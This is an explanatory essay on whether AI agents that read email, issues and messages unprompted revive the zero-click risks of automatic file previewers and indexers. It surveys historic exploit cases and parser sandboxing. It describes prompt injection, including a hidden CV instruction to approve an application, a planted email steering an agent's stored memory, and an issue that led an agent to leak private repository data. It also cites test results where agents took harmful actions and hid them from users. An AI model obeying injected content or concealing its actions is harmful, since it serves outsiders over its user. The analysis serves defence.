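# Should AI Agents Read Untrusted Content Before Anyone Asks?

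## What it means for an agent to read content unasked

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as sending mail or running code, over several steps. Many agents read incoming email, chat messages, calendar invitations and bug reports before anyone asks them to. Mail programs, phones and desktop search tools have long opened incoming files automatically to draw thumbnails, show previews or build indexes, and for more than two decades attackers have sent files designed to take over a device when this happens. Software makers responded by confining the code that opens files to a restricted process (a sandbox), waiting to display an item until a person chose to open it (deferred rendering), and rebuilding files from elements known to be safe (content disarm). Whether agents bring back the old problem, and whether the old remedies help, depends on how a program reads a file and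 how a language model reads text.

### How a file can attack a program

A file reaches a program as a row of bytes, which the program's parser turns into a structure the program can use, with parts such as a title and a picture. Many formats put a number before each piece of data to give its length. Suppose the number before a picture's caption is 10, but the caption is 500 bytes long. A faulty parser sets aside 10 bytes of memory and then copies in the whole caption, so the other 490 bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory. Sometimes that memory determines which code the program runs next, which lets the person who wrote the caption choose that code. Programmers call this a memory-safety bug, an error that lets crafted input make a program read or write memory it should not.

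Such a bug is worse when nobody has to open the file. Security researchers use "attack surface" for all the code and behaviour that an outsider's input can reach, and "zero-click" for an attack in which the victim need not open, click or approve anything. AI features have been increasing the attack surface open to zero-click attacks. Google Project Zero, which hunts for software flaws, pointed out in January 2026 that Google Messages now automatically decodes incoming audio attachments to transcribe them. This exposes audio decoders on most Android phones to files sent by strangers. The team had found a length error much like the one above in a widely used Dolby decoder, which could write more data than fitted in the space it had reserved. It combined this with a second bug to build a working zero-click attack on a Pixel 9 phone (fixes were out by 5 January). The attack exploited the ordinary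 decoder that runs before transcription and did not need to fool any AI. An agent that reads attachments also relies on decoders to process them first.

### How text can attack a language model

A language model takes in one stream of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next token. This stream, called the context window, contains everything the model has to work with: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any email or web page the software has fetched. An agent acts by writing a request to use a tool into the same stream, for example to search a mailbox. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the stream, and the model continues from there.

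Instructions and fetched content reach a model in the same form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may well do it. This is prompt injection, in which content makes a model follow an outsider's wishes in place of its user's. Buffer overflows (the caption bug above) also involve data that acts as instructions, but David C thinks the comparison can mislead. Engineers can make a database or a processor keep data and instructions apart, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce, so he thinks prompt injection may never go away completely.

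The damage untrusted content can do depends on what data the agent can see and what actions it can take while it reads. A model that only scores CVs can return a wrong score. For a model with tools, David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### Three kinds of reading

Content can also do harm without containing any instructions. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal agents, opens with an email that appears to come from a colleague and recommends a particular software version for an upcoming deployment. Suppose the recommendation is bad. The email can reach an agent in three ways.

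In *requested reading*, the user opens the email and asks the agent whether the advice is sound. The user has seen who sent it, knows what the agent is reading, and can check the answer against the email.

*Incidental reading* happens when the user asks about something else and the system pulls in the item. For example, the user has not noticed the email, but on Thursday asks the agent which version to deploy. The agent searches the mailbox, finds the email and bases its answer on it.

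*Unrequested reading.* In the case Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent goes through the mailbox in the background while the user is away, reads the email and stores its recommendation in memory. Several days later the user, who has never read the email, asks the agent to deploy the software, and it picks the recommended version.

"Before any human asks" covers both incidental and unrequested reading, because in neither case does anyone ask about the email, but the two pose different problems. With incidental reading, a person is waiting for an answer and might notice something odd in it. The outsider has to guess what that person will ask about and write something the search will select, and the agent may still never read it. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers disclosed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, worked this way. With unrequested reading, getting an item into a source the agent checks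 can be enough, and often nobody is watching when the agent reads it. Zhang and colleagues add that an answer to a live question is likely to come with a reference the user can inspect, while a recommendation the agent absorbed days earlier tends to come back as the agent's own knowledge, with its origin lost. Their argument rests on how these agents work, so a product that recorded the source of every stored note would weaken it.

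A standing rule such as "when my manager emails, draft a reply" is a borderline case. The user has asked for something, once and in advance, but has not seen the email that triggers the rule, so it makes most sense to group this with unrequested reading.

### How a background run works

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that spread quickly in early 2026, is a convenient example because its documentation is public. Its scheduled wake-up was called a "heartbeat" and, as of April 2026, ran every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. At each heartbeat, the software sent the model a fixed prompt in place of a user's message, telling it to read and follow a short checklist. One sample checklist included a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. The model could then use its tools as in any other turn. If nothing needed attention, it replied with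 an agreed marker, and the software discarded the reply without showing it to the user.

By default, all this happened in the agent's main session, the same conversation it had with the user, though owners could choose to give each heartbeat a fresh session. In the main session, an email the agent read at 3 a.m. could still be in the context window when the user wrote to it later that morning. When a conversation outgrew the window, the software compressed the older turns into a summary. The agent could also save parts of the conversation to long-term memory, in files that later conversations could load.

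OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with general scheduled jobs. But according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup still creates one "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation and stays silent when it has nothing to report. Owners can delete it permanently or have a check start from a fresh context. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar quiet wake-up for Hermes, another personal agent, but the user sets the interval and the task.

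Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. This does not screen the emails, web pages and documents that the agent fetches, and OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that these can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. The same page describes an optional Gmail connection that passes incoming messages to an agent. Each message gets its own session, which keeps it out of other conversations, but the agent reading it keeps its usual tools and permissions unless the owner restricts them.

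### Products that read by default

Gmail is the clearest example of the shift from requested to automatic reading. Before 29 May 2025, mobile app users had to tap "Summarize this email" to get a summary. From that day, summaries appeared automatically above long threads, according to Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025). In January 2026, Google began rolling out automatic thread summaries to everyone at no cost, starting in the US. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, reported a further expansion to work and school accounts in November. Declining is awkward because people who want Google's Gemini model in Docs and Sheets must also accept it in Gmail, a requirement Hawkins (2026) complained about in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*.

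A summary above a thread that someone has just opened is close to requested reading, since the person chose the thread. AI Inbox is further from it, because Gemini has to go through mail the person has not selected to pick out important messages and list to-dos from them. According to Mehta's *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (2026), AI Inbox reached paying Workspace customers in October 2026, but only English speakers in the US. Other mail services have added similar features. Digital Matters' *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026) lists preview summaries and priority sorting in Apple Mail and message summaries in Yahoo Mail, while Outlook's Copilot summary still runs only when the user asks for it.

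Incidental reading has become routine too. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) describes a system that lets Gemini tasks in Workspace draw on a user's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive without the user supplying the context each time. Gmail's search bar now answers questions from across the mailbox, according to Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026).

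These features mostly produce text for a person to read. Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, has far more authority. It can draft, forward and reply to email, change calendar entries and edit files. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes two ways to have it read mail unprompted. A task can run at set times, such as seven every morning, or a "Gmail monitor" can start one when an email matching a filter arrives. In a launch demonstration that Gizmodo covered, Spark updated a document listing what guests would bring to a block party when a related email came in. Spark is designed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending messages and modifying data, but Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

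Agents can also read content unasked in software projects. On a public GitHub repository, outsiders can file bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets maintainers describe a task in plain English and have a coding agent do it. When GitHub (2026) released a technical preview in February, it listed new issues, proposed code changes and timed schedules among the possible triggers. One use it suggested is "continuous triage", in which the agent summarises, labels and routes each new issue. The tool has been generally available on free and paid plans since 28 October, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). A maintainer has to set up the workflow, but after that nobody needs to approve each reading. The agent's access is read-only by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. InfoQ's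 *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not extend to workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, so much of the protection depends on configuration.

Companies build agents that read content unasked because people receive more material than they can get through. In *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google cites record email volume and promises a "proactive inbox assistant". Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) gives the example of a parent who wants the school's emails sorted, even while the phone is locked, so as not to miss a permission-slip deadline. An assistant that had to wait for a question could not warn the parent about a deadline they had forgotten. For software teams, the attraction is scale. GitHub (2026) quotes a customer, the car retailer Carvana, on using agents for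 changes that span multiple repositories.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report of one successful attack is enough to show that the attack is possible. In *GitLost*, Levi reported for the security company Noma that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get GitHub's agent to leak data from its private ones. The report doesn't show how often the attack would work, or against how many real configurations. Noma also sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to publish the alarming cases.

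Measured success rates for prompt injection depend on the test conditions, so they don't give the chance that a given malicious email will work against a given inbox assistant. The figures OpenClaw quotes show how much the conditions matter. In a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (both models have since had successors). The organisers counted an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, which lowered the rates. In other tests, attackers who adapted to the defence they faced got past leading defences more than 80% of the time.

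Attackers already target automation that reads content on arrival, and they can do so quickly. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, retells findings by the security firm Radware about at least 83 hostile issues, code proposals and comments that someone posted to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. The targets were ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. These scripts run when a post arrives and can paste its text into a command. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in only two cases and could not tell whether any code had changed. Such counts also leave out undetected attacks, which are a particular worry with agents whose background runs are silent by design.

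## Case reports of files that attacked software before anyone opened them

In the late 1990s, Microsoft's mail programs Outlook and Outlook Express displayed formatted messages with the same engine as the Internet Explorer browser. An email could therefore do much of what a hostile web page could. Outlook Express also had a preview pane, which displayed a message as soon as the user moved the cursor to it.

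### Email that ran in the preview pane

BubbleBoy, which made headlines in November 1999, was the first worm (a program that spreads copies of itself) to travel by email without an attachment, according to *Bubbleboy*, a description by the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure. In Outlook it ran when the user opened the message, but in Outlook Express previewing it was enough. The worm put a file in the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically. After the next restart, it mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address books.

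BubbleBoy used a developers' component that came with Internet Explorer and could create and change files. Microsoft had wrongly marked the component as safe for scripts to use, so BubbleBoy did not need a memory-safety bug. Microsoft (1999) warned that a web page could use the component to do anything on the computer that the user could do. On 31 August, more than two months before the BubbleBoy headlines, Microsoft released a patch that made Internet Explorer ask the user before loading it.

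The BubbleBoy worm barely spread. In *The Bubbleboy who Cried Wolf*, Rothman found that only three contributors to the WildList, a register of viruses in circulation, had reported it. He blamed antivirus companies for the alarm and noted that, more than a year later, no common virus ran without the user's help.

Rothman was right about BubbleBoy but had overlooked Kak, a worm that used the same component and also ran when someone opened or previewed a message in Outlook Express. According to F-Secure, Kak then replaced the user's email signature with an infected file, so every message the person sent carried a copy. It spread after the patch was available. *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000), from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, recorded a stream of Kak infections from late February 2000 and no direct reports of BubbleBoy. An online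 shop, ShoppingPlanet.com, sent Kak to more than 50,000 subscribers, according to Kaspersky's *Script Viruses Approaching* (2000).

Comparing Kak with LoveLetter gives a rough idea of how much a virus gained from running automatically. Kak could run in the preview pane, while LoveLetter relied on people being curious enough to open it, and the two did about equally well in 2000. Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence* table for that year attributes 10.23% of confirmed reports to Kak and 11.07% to LoveLetter. The antivirus company Sophos attributed 17% of its support calls that year to Kak and 14.5% to LoveLetter. LoveLetter rose and faded quickly, while Kak stayed in Sophos's monthly top three until November, Computable (2000) reported. Running in the preview pane may have helped Kak last.

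Nimda, a worm that appeared in September 2001, exploited a different mistake. Internet Explorer used a table to decide how to handle each part of a message by its declared type, such as text or sound. CERT/CC's *Certain MIME types can cause Internet Explorer to execute arbitrary code* (2001) explained that the table was set to open a few types without asking the user. Microsoft's *Incorrect MIME Header Can Cause IE to Execute E-mail Attachment* (2001) called these types "unusual". Nimda's emails declared an attached program to be a sound file, and vulnerable computers ran it.

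Opening or previewing an email that carried the Nimda worm was enough to run it with the user's privileges, according to CERT/CC (2001). The worm also left copies on shared network drives, where selecting one in Windows Explorer with previews turned on might infect another computer. But Nimda spread through web servers and web pages too, so we can't judge how dangerous mail previews were from the size of the outbreak. Microsoft had released a patch almost six months before the outbreak.

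Some other mail programs weren't vulnerable. Netscape told CERT/CC that its software always made users click a link before opening an attachment. The maker of Mulberry, a smaller mail program, said the program displayed only simple styled text and never ran scripts. These were the companies' own claims, but they show that automatic opening was a design choice even in 2001.

### A reminder that leaked a login

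Attackers could exploit CVE-2023-23397, a flaw in Outlook for Windows that Microsoft patched in March 2023, without Outlook displaying their message. Outlook lets people choose a sound for a reminder and stores the sound file's location with the item. An attacker could send an item with a reminder whose sound file was on the attacker's own server. When the reminder came due, Outlook contacted the server and sent it a hash, a scrambled form of the user's login details. The attacker could use the hash to log in to other systems as that user or try to recover the password from it.

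Microsoft explained in its guide for investigators that Outlook only had to be running when the reminder came due. The sender could delay the attack by setting the reminder for a future date, and a recurring reminder could leak the hash repeatedly. The hash belonged to whoever was signed in to Windows, even if the message had come to a different mailbox. The sender gained no direct control of the computer.

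Microsoft traced possible attacks to April 2022, 11 months before the patch. It attributed attacks to a group it calls Forest Blizzard, which the US and UK governments have linked to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft (2023) reported that the targets were a limited number of government, transport, energy and military organisations in Europe. After stealing a login, the attackers sometimes changed a mailbox's permissions so that any logged-in user could read it, which let them back in even after a password reset.

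The fix made Outlook play reminder sounds only from local or trusted locations. Microsoft also made its mail servers remove the sound setting from messages. Researchers at Akamai, an internet security company, later found two ways around Outlook's location check and a bug in how Windows read sound files. Microsoft patched the first bypass that May. Barnea (2023), in *Mute the Sound*, combined a bypass with the sound file bug to run code through Outlook without a click. TechTarget found no reports of anyone using the combination in an attack.

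### A picture that ran when a program indexed it

The best-documented early case of an indexer setting off an attack involved Windows Metafile, an old picture format that stores a drawing as a list of commands. One command, meant for cancelling print jobs, let the file supply code for Windows to run. On 28 December 2005, F-Secure warned that criminals were already using this to install spyware through websites. Fully patched Windows XP computers were vulnerable.

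F-Secure's *News from the Lab* (2005) reports that company staff downloaded a hostile picture file to a test machine, which became infected even though the command-line tool they used doesn't display files. Google Desktop, a program for searching the files on a PC, had detected the new picture and used a Windows component to extract details for its index, which ran the hostile code. On a machine without an indexer, viewing the folder in Windows Explorer was enough to run it.

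Participants in the mailing-list discussion *"Google" vulnerable to WMF?* (Murphy, 2006) disagreed over who was at fault. One pointed out that the faulty code belonged to Windows. Murphy replied that Google Desktop in effect opened the file without the user doing anything, which made it "uniquely bad". Both had a point, because only Microsoft could repair the component, and Google Desktop triggered the attack from a picture that was merely saved on the disk.

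Microsoft did not know at first whether its own desktop search had the same problem. Fendley's *Microsoft Advisory* quotes an advisory of 30 December in which the company said it was "not aware" of any issue. Three days later, Brandon (2006), a member of Microsoft's desktop search team, published test results in *Desktop Search and the WMF vulnerability*. Indexing a hostile file saved on the disk triggered the attack, but indexing the same sample as an Outlook attachment did not. Brandon wrote that the team used a special process for email attachments because the software would probably index them long before anyone read the message. He credited this process with preventing the attack, although the test used one sample file and he did not explain how the protection worked.

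Microsoft released a patch on 5 January 2006 that removed support for the dangerous command in picture files. By then, more than 1,100 web addresses were spreading 200 separate exploits, according to Voorhees in *The December Storm of WMF*. Microsoft (2006) wrote in its bulletin that an attack required someone to be logged on and "reading e-mail or visiting Web sites", but F-Secure's experience had already contradicted this. Successful attackers got the rights of the logged-on user, which on many home computers meant full control.

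Blocking files with the format's usual extension did not help, because Windows recognised renamed pictures by their contents. Microsoft had known that this kind of command could be dangerous. Smith (2006), in *Microsoft knew about the WMF flaw for years*, quotes a company blog post explaining that some programs, notably Internet Explorer, would not process such commands. But that did not protect people when other software passed the file to the vulnerable component.

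### Icons and thumbnails

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, spread partly through a flaw in how Windows displayed icons. A shortcut file could take its icon from a library of program code, and when Windows loaded the library to get the icon, it could run hostile code in the library. Someone who plugged in an infected USB stick and looked at its contents could therefore infect the computer without opening any of the files.

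An attacker who exploited the shortcut flaw CVE-2010-2568 gained the same rights as the local user, according to Microsoft (2010). Vulners' *CVE-2010-2568* records that malware aimed at Siemens industrial control systems was using the flaw by July 2010. Microsoft patched it on 2 August by tightening the checks on where a shortcut's icon could come from, according to its announcement that day. The patch didn't fully work, and Microsoft had to patch the flaw again in March 2015, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft patches flaw exploited by Stuxnet* (2015).

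Linux desktops had similar problems. In November 2016, the security researcher Chris Evans published an attack on Ubuntu that used a music file for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console. These files contain small programs for the console's processor, so a player has to imitate the processor to produce the sound. Ubuntu's media software included such a player, and Evans found memory-safety bugs in it. Viewing a folder that contained the file could trigger the attack, because the file manager passed the file to the media software to make a thumbnail. The hostile code then ran with the user's permissions.

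Evans followed this in December with an attack using a Super Nintendo music file. Chrome saved the file to the Downloads folder without asking, and Tracker, the GNOME desktop's file indexer, then opened it automatically. Linux distributions fixed or removed the faulty players. There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack.

Seven years later, Kevin Backhouse of GitHub Security Lab found a memory-safety bug in libcue, a small library that reads the track lists of CDs. GNOME's indexer used libcue to read any track list it found in certain folders, including Downloads. If a GNOME user clicked a link that downloaded a malicious track list, the indexer could open it and run the attacker's code. Backhouse demonstrated this on Ubuntu and Fedora. The indexer had a sandbox, but a gap in it let his code run with the user's ordinary permissions. The maintainers fixed libcue in October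 2023, and no attacks became public.

### Antivirus scanners

Antivirus programs open many files that people never look at, often with more power over the computer than the user has. To check a compressed program, for example, a scanner may need to unpack it first. In 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Google Project Zero reported serious bugs in the unpacking code in Symantec and Norton products. On Windows, Symantec ran some of this code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a successful attack could take over the whole machine. On Linux and Macs, the code ran with full administrator rights.

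An attacker only had to email the file to the victim, because the scanner would examine it on arrival. Ormandy had sent Symantec a report with an example file in a password-protected archive, and he suspected that the company's own mail server had guessed the password, scanned the file and crashed. Symantec fixed the bugs that May and June.

A year later, Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar problem in Microsoft's malware scanner, which was on by default in recent versions of Windows. To judge whether a script was harmful, the scanner ran it in its own interpreter. A bug in the interpreter could give a hostile script control of the scanner, which had full system privileges and no sandbox. An email or instant message could deliver the script, and the victim did not have to read the message. Microsoft fixed the bug within days through the scanner's automatic updates.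 Neither company knew of any attacks using these flaws.

Stopping automatic scanning would also have removed a protection. During the Metafile outbreak, F-Secure had seen 57 versions of the hostile pictures by 29 December, a week before Microsoft's patch, and its antivirus program detected all of them.

### Phones

In July 2015, Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium disclosed a set of memory-safety bugs in Stagefright, the library that Android used to play audio and video. Many phones downloaded and processed multimedia messages automatically. An attacker who knew someone's phone number could send a hostile video, and the phone might run the attacker's code before the owner saw the message. The process that ran Stagefright could use the camera and microphone, and it had wider privileges on some models.

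Zimperium estimated that about 950 million devices were vulnerable. Google sent patches to phone makers, stopped its messaging apps from processing incoming videos automatically, and later redesigned Android's media software. In 2017, Google said it still knew of no confirmed attack on a user through Stagefright.

A 2025 attack on iPhone users shows how automatic processing can link flaws in two companies' products. WhatsApp did not properly check some of the messages it uses to sync a person's linked devices, so an outsider could make the app process content from a web address of their choosing. Apple's ImageIO, which decodes images on its devices, had a separate memory-safety bug. WhatsApp believed that attackers had combined the two flaws against specific people, and it notified fewer than 200 users. Both companies released fixes that summer. The public accounts do not establish what privileges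 the attackers gained.

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Component | Attacker's privilege | Known use | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BubbleBoy and Kak, 1999 | Opening or previewing an email | Scripting component in Internet Explorer | The user's | BubbleBoy rare, Kak widespread | Browser asks before loading the component |
| Nimda, 2001 | Opening or previewing an email, among other routes | Internet Explorer's table of file types | The user's, by the email route | Widespread worm | Corrected handling of unusual types |
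| Windows Metafile, 2005–06 | Visiting a website, viewing a folder or indexing a file | Windows graphics software | The user's | Criminals, before the patch | Dangerous command removed |
| Shortcut icon, 2010 | Viewing a folder | Windows icon display | The user's | Stuxnet, before the patch | Stricter checks, repaired in 2015 |
| Stagefright, 2015 | Receiving a multimedia message | Android media library | The media process's, higher on some phones | No confirmed attacks | Patches, and less automatic processing |
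| Symantec, 2016 | File arriving by email or download | Antivirus unpacking code | Kernel or administrator | Researchers only | Product updates |
| Linux console music, 2016 | Viewing a folder, or saving a download | Media players used for thumbnails and indexing | The user's | Researchers only | Players fixed or removed |
| Microsoft scanner, 2017 | File or message arriving | Script interpreter in the scanner | Full system | Researchers only | Automatic update |
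| Outlook reminder, 2023 | Reminder coming due | Reminder-sound feature | The user's login, no code on the computer | Russian state group, before the patch | Remote sounds blocked, check later bypassed |
| libcue, 2023 | Clicking a link that saves a file | Track-list library used by GNOME's indexer | The user's | Researchers only | Library fixed |
| WhatsApp and ImageIO, 2025 | Receiving a hostile synchronisation message | WhatsApp and Apple's picture decoder | Not public | Targeted attacks, before the Apple patch | Both products patched |

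### Whether the trigger moved towards mere arrival

The dates of these cases don't show a steady progression from attacks that needed people to open a file, to attacks that needed only a preview, to attacks that needed only the file's arrival. LoveLetter needed people to open an attachment in 2000, a year after BubbleBoy could run in a preview. Stuxnet's icon trick needed someone to look at a folder in 2010, five years after Google Desktop could trigger the Metafile attack without anyone viewing the file. In 2023, the Outlook flaw needed only a reminder to come due, while the libcue attack needed a click.

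What triggered an attack depended on what the product did automatically. Google Desktop indexed new files as they appeared, so saving a malicious file was enough. Windows Explorer drew icons when someone viewed a folder, so the attacker had to wait until someone did. Phones that fetched multimedia messages on arrival could be attacked in a way that a 1999 mail program couldn't.

Most of the cases here in which receiving a message or file could be enough for an attack date from 2015 or later. This gives some support to the idea of a shift, but it may partly reflect where researchers were looking. In January 2006, Brandon described attachments being indexed before anyone read them, so the opportunity existed long before the Symantec and Stagefright reports.

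An attack's trigger is also separate from the work an attacker has to do to reach it. The libcue attack required the user to click a link, not the track list itself, and the user might never have noticed that a file had been saved. The Outlook attack required no click, but Outlook had to be open when the reminder came due. The labels "one-click" and "zero-click" are accurate, but they don't show which attack would catch more people.

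### What the cases have in common

Many of the attacks used formats that few people needed. Hardly any Ubuntu users wanted thumbnails for Nintendo music files, and most GNOME users had no CD track lists to index. Nimda relied on unusual message types, and the Pixel 9 attack went through a Dolby decoder for a format that strangers rarely send. FORCEDENTRY, a 2021 attack on Apple's iMessage, used an old format for compressing scanned pages. Supporting another format takes developers little effort, and users usually don't know it is there, but an attacker can pick the least-tested format the software will open.

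Developers often did not realise what their features exposed. Microsoft took several days to discover that its own desktop search could trigger the Metafile attack. Outlook's designers presumably thought of reminder sounds as a personal setting, not as something a stranger could control. The maintainers of a small library like libcue could hardly keep track of every program that passed it downloaded files. In each case, someone had connected a convenient feature to software built for another purpose, and the combination created the danger.

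Some of the flaws, particularly those in antivirus scanners, were much more dangerous in theory because the software ran with high privileges. But most known real-world attacks gave the attacker the user's ordinary rights or login, which was enough to spread worms, install spyware and read government mailboxes.

Few of the attacks before 2015 needed a memory-safety bug. BubbleBoy, Kak, Nimda, the Metafile pictures, Stuxnet's icons and the Outlook reminder all made software do something its designers had built it to do, such as run a script or load a library. Rewriting the parsers in a memory-safe language would not have stopped any of them. All of them led to real attacks except BubbleBoy, which barely spread, while most of the memory-safety bugs in the table have no known victims.

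One possible reason is that misusing a feature tends to be easier and more reliable than corrupting memory. Barnea told TechTarget that, of his two Outlook flaws, attackers were more likely to use the bypass because the sound-reading bug was harder to exploit. The ImageIO attack and FORCEDENTRY show that well-funded attackers can corrupt memory too. The sample consists of famous cases, so the contrast may be weaker across all flaws.

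Some fixes lasted better than others. For the shortcut icons and the Outlook reminder, Microsoft kept the feature and added a check on where the icon or sound came from. Both checks later needed repair, and Akamai noted that the Outlook check gave attackers new code to target. For Metafile pictures, Microsoft removed the dangerous command. That left no similar check to bypass, but it also removed a feature that some old files might have used. Two failed checks are too few for a general rule, but they are a reason to ask whether anyone needs a feature before trying to make it safe.

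### How often automatic processing did no harm

None of these reports includes how many files the software opened without trouble, so readers can't use them to work out the risk of automatic processing. People publish an account when something goes wrong or when a researcher finds a new way to attack, not when an indexer reads a million ordinary photographs. Previewers, indexers and scanners must have processed an enormous number of files over more than two decades, and the overwhelming majority were presumably harmless.

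The available figures don't measure the share of emails that carried such an attack, or the share of previews that caused an infection. Kak's 10.23% is its share of virus reports, and it may not even be a share of the year's total. The "instances" in Virus Bulletin's table include fractions and imply a total of about 1,200, which is what adding up 12 months of percentages would give. If the table was compiled that way, a month with few reports counted as much as a month with many.

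Zimperium estimated that 950 million phones were exposed, but Google knew of no confirmed attack on any of them. The WhatsApp attack had fewer than 200 notified victims among billions of users. Based on these numbers, the chance of someone with an ordinary inbox being attacked through any one of these flaws was probably often tiny. The average would be a poor guide to the risk for a journalist or official whom a government wanted to spy on.

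The count of known victims is also too low. Microsoft warned that the Outlook attack left very few traces on the victim's computer, and the first signs of it date from almost a year before the patch. Attackers who pay for a flaw or spend months finding one have good reason to use it sparingly, because wide use makes discovery more likely. "Researchers only" in the table therefore means only that no attack became public.

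We also can't tell from case reports how many victims would have been safe if the software had waited. Some people whose computers were infected with Kak through a preview would have opened the message anyway, just as millions opened LoveLetter. Waiting helps most with files that nobody would have chosen to open, such as a track list or a stray file of game console music.

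## How sandboxed and memory-safe parsers fared in use

Most software makers kept the features that open files automatically and tried to make them safer. Some assumed their parsers had bugs and limited what an attacker would gain by taking one over. Others rewrote parsers in programming languages that prevent most memory-safety bugs.

### How a sandboxed parser works

When a phone receives a video, the messaging app may need a thumbnail. If the app decodes the video itself, a bug in the decoder can give the sender access to everything the app can reach, such as the user's messages and contacts. In a sandboxed design, the app passes the file to a separate process that only decodes. The operating system blocks this process from using the camera, reading the user's files or connecting to the internet.

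The decoder still needs some services from the kernel, such as allocating memory, and requests them through system calls. Kernels offer hundreds of these calls, and any of them might have a bug, so developers write a filter that lists the few a decoder needs. If the process makes any other call, the kernel blocks it or shuts the process down.

The decoder then returns a very simple result, such as a width, a height and a block of colour values. The app checks that the block is the right size and draws the picture. This check is much easier to write correctly than a whole video decoder. If a hostile file crashes the decoder, the user loses a thumbnail and the system starts a new process.

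An attacker who takes over a sandboxed decoder can corrupt the thumbnail, but needs a second bug to do much more. That bug might be in the kernel, in another program the decoder can contact, or in the code that handles the result. The protection a sandbox gives therefore depends largely on how much the process inside it can still reach.

### Android after Stagefright

The Stagefright bugs of 2015 were serious partly because the faulty code ran in mediaserver. This single process did most of Android's media work and had all the permissions that work required, including access to the camera, microphone, phone, Bluetooth and internet. Austin and Vander Stoep (2016), of Android's security team, traced the bugs mainly to code that parses file formats and to codecs, the components that compress and decompress audio and video. This code needed hardly any of those permissions.

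Android 7 split mediaserver into several processes with fewer permissions each. An attacker who took over the Stagefright library could no longer use the camera, microphone, photos, phone or internet, and a system-call filter made the kernel harder to attack. The Android team also had the compiler add checks to the arithmetic in the media code. In many of the Stagefright bugs, a calculation had overflowed, meaning that its result was too big for the space that held it and wrapped around to a small number, so the program reserved too little memory. The checks stop the program when this happens. Austin and Vander Stoep found that the checks alone blocked most of the reported Stagefright bugs, although the media team had to work hard to stop harmless overflows from crashing the program.

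Some codecs stayed in mediaserver despite the split because of dependencies on outside suppliers, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Media framework hardening*.

In 2019, Android 10 moved its software codecs into a tighter sandbox with no access to hardware drivers. *Queue the Hardening Enhancements* (Vander Stoep and Zhang, 2019) reported that about 80% of the serious media bugs of 2018 had been in software codecs. It added that Android would now rate such bugs as less severe, because the sandbox limited the harm.

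The new ratings probably account for some of the best-looking result in Android's record. Google's *Data Driven Security Hardening in Android* (2021) says that nobody reported a Critical media bug reachable from the internet in 2020, after a large number of such reports since 2015. The lower ratings were reasonable, because an attacker gained less from each bug, but zero Critical bugs doesn't mean the decoders had stopped having bugs. Google also warned that bug reports are a biased measure, because researchers concentrate on components where others have already found bugs.

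Android runs media code in separate processes, which Android Authority describes as much more secure but inefficient. The site reports that Android 16 addresses the inefficiency with software audio codecs that run inside the app's own process. Those codecs lose the protection of a separate process, so they need to be safe in some other way.

### BlastDoor and the attack that went around it

Apple introduced BlastDoor, a sandboxed parser for iMessage, with iOS 14 in 2020. Groß (2021), a Project Zero researcher, spent about a week working out how it operated. An incoming message passes through at least seven processes. One receives it and another decrypts it, but BlastDoor does almost all the parsing. It returns a record with labelled fields, such as the text and the participants, that the other processes use. BlastDoor also prepares link previews, because the phone does this before the user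 touches anything.

BlastDoor could not use the network or hardware drivers, and it could open almost no files. Apple wrote most of it in Swift, a mostly memory-safe language, though some steps still relied on older code. Apple also slowed trial-and-error attacks by delaying restarts. iOS normally restarts a crashed service after about 10 seconds, but for BlastDoor the wait doubled with repeated crashes, up to 20 minutes. Groß estimated that an attack that had taken minutes might now take several hours or half a day.

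Apple had written a list of system calls that BlastDoor was permitted to make but had not yet switched on the rule that would block the others, so BlastDoor could still make any call. Groß expected Apple to enforce the list soon and thought the redesign was probably close to the best possible without breaking older messages.

In 2021, the research group Citizen Lab captured FORCEDENTRY, an iMessage attack on a Saudi activist, and attributed it to NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments. The attack reached a parser outside BlastDoor. Beer and Groß (2021) traced the gap to animated GIFs, which Apple wanted to loop endlessly. Before showing a message, iMessage passed any attachment with a name ending in ".gif" to another process. The developers probably meant this step to copy the file and change its loop setting, but it decoded the whole picture.

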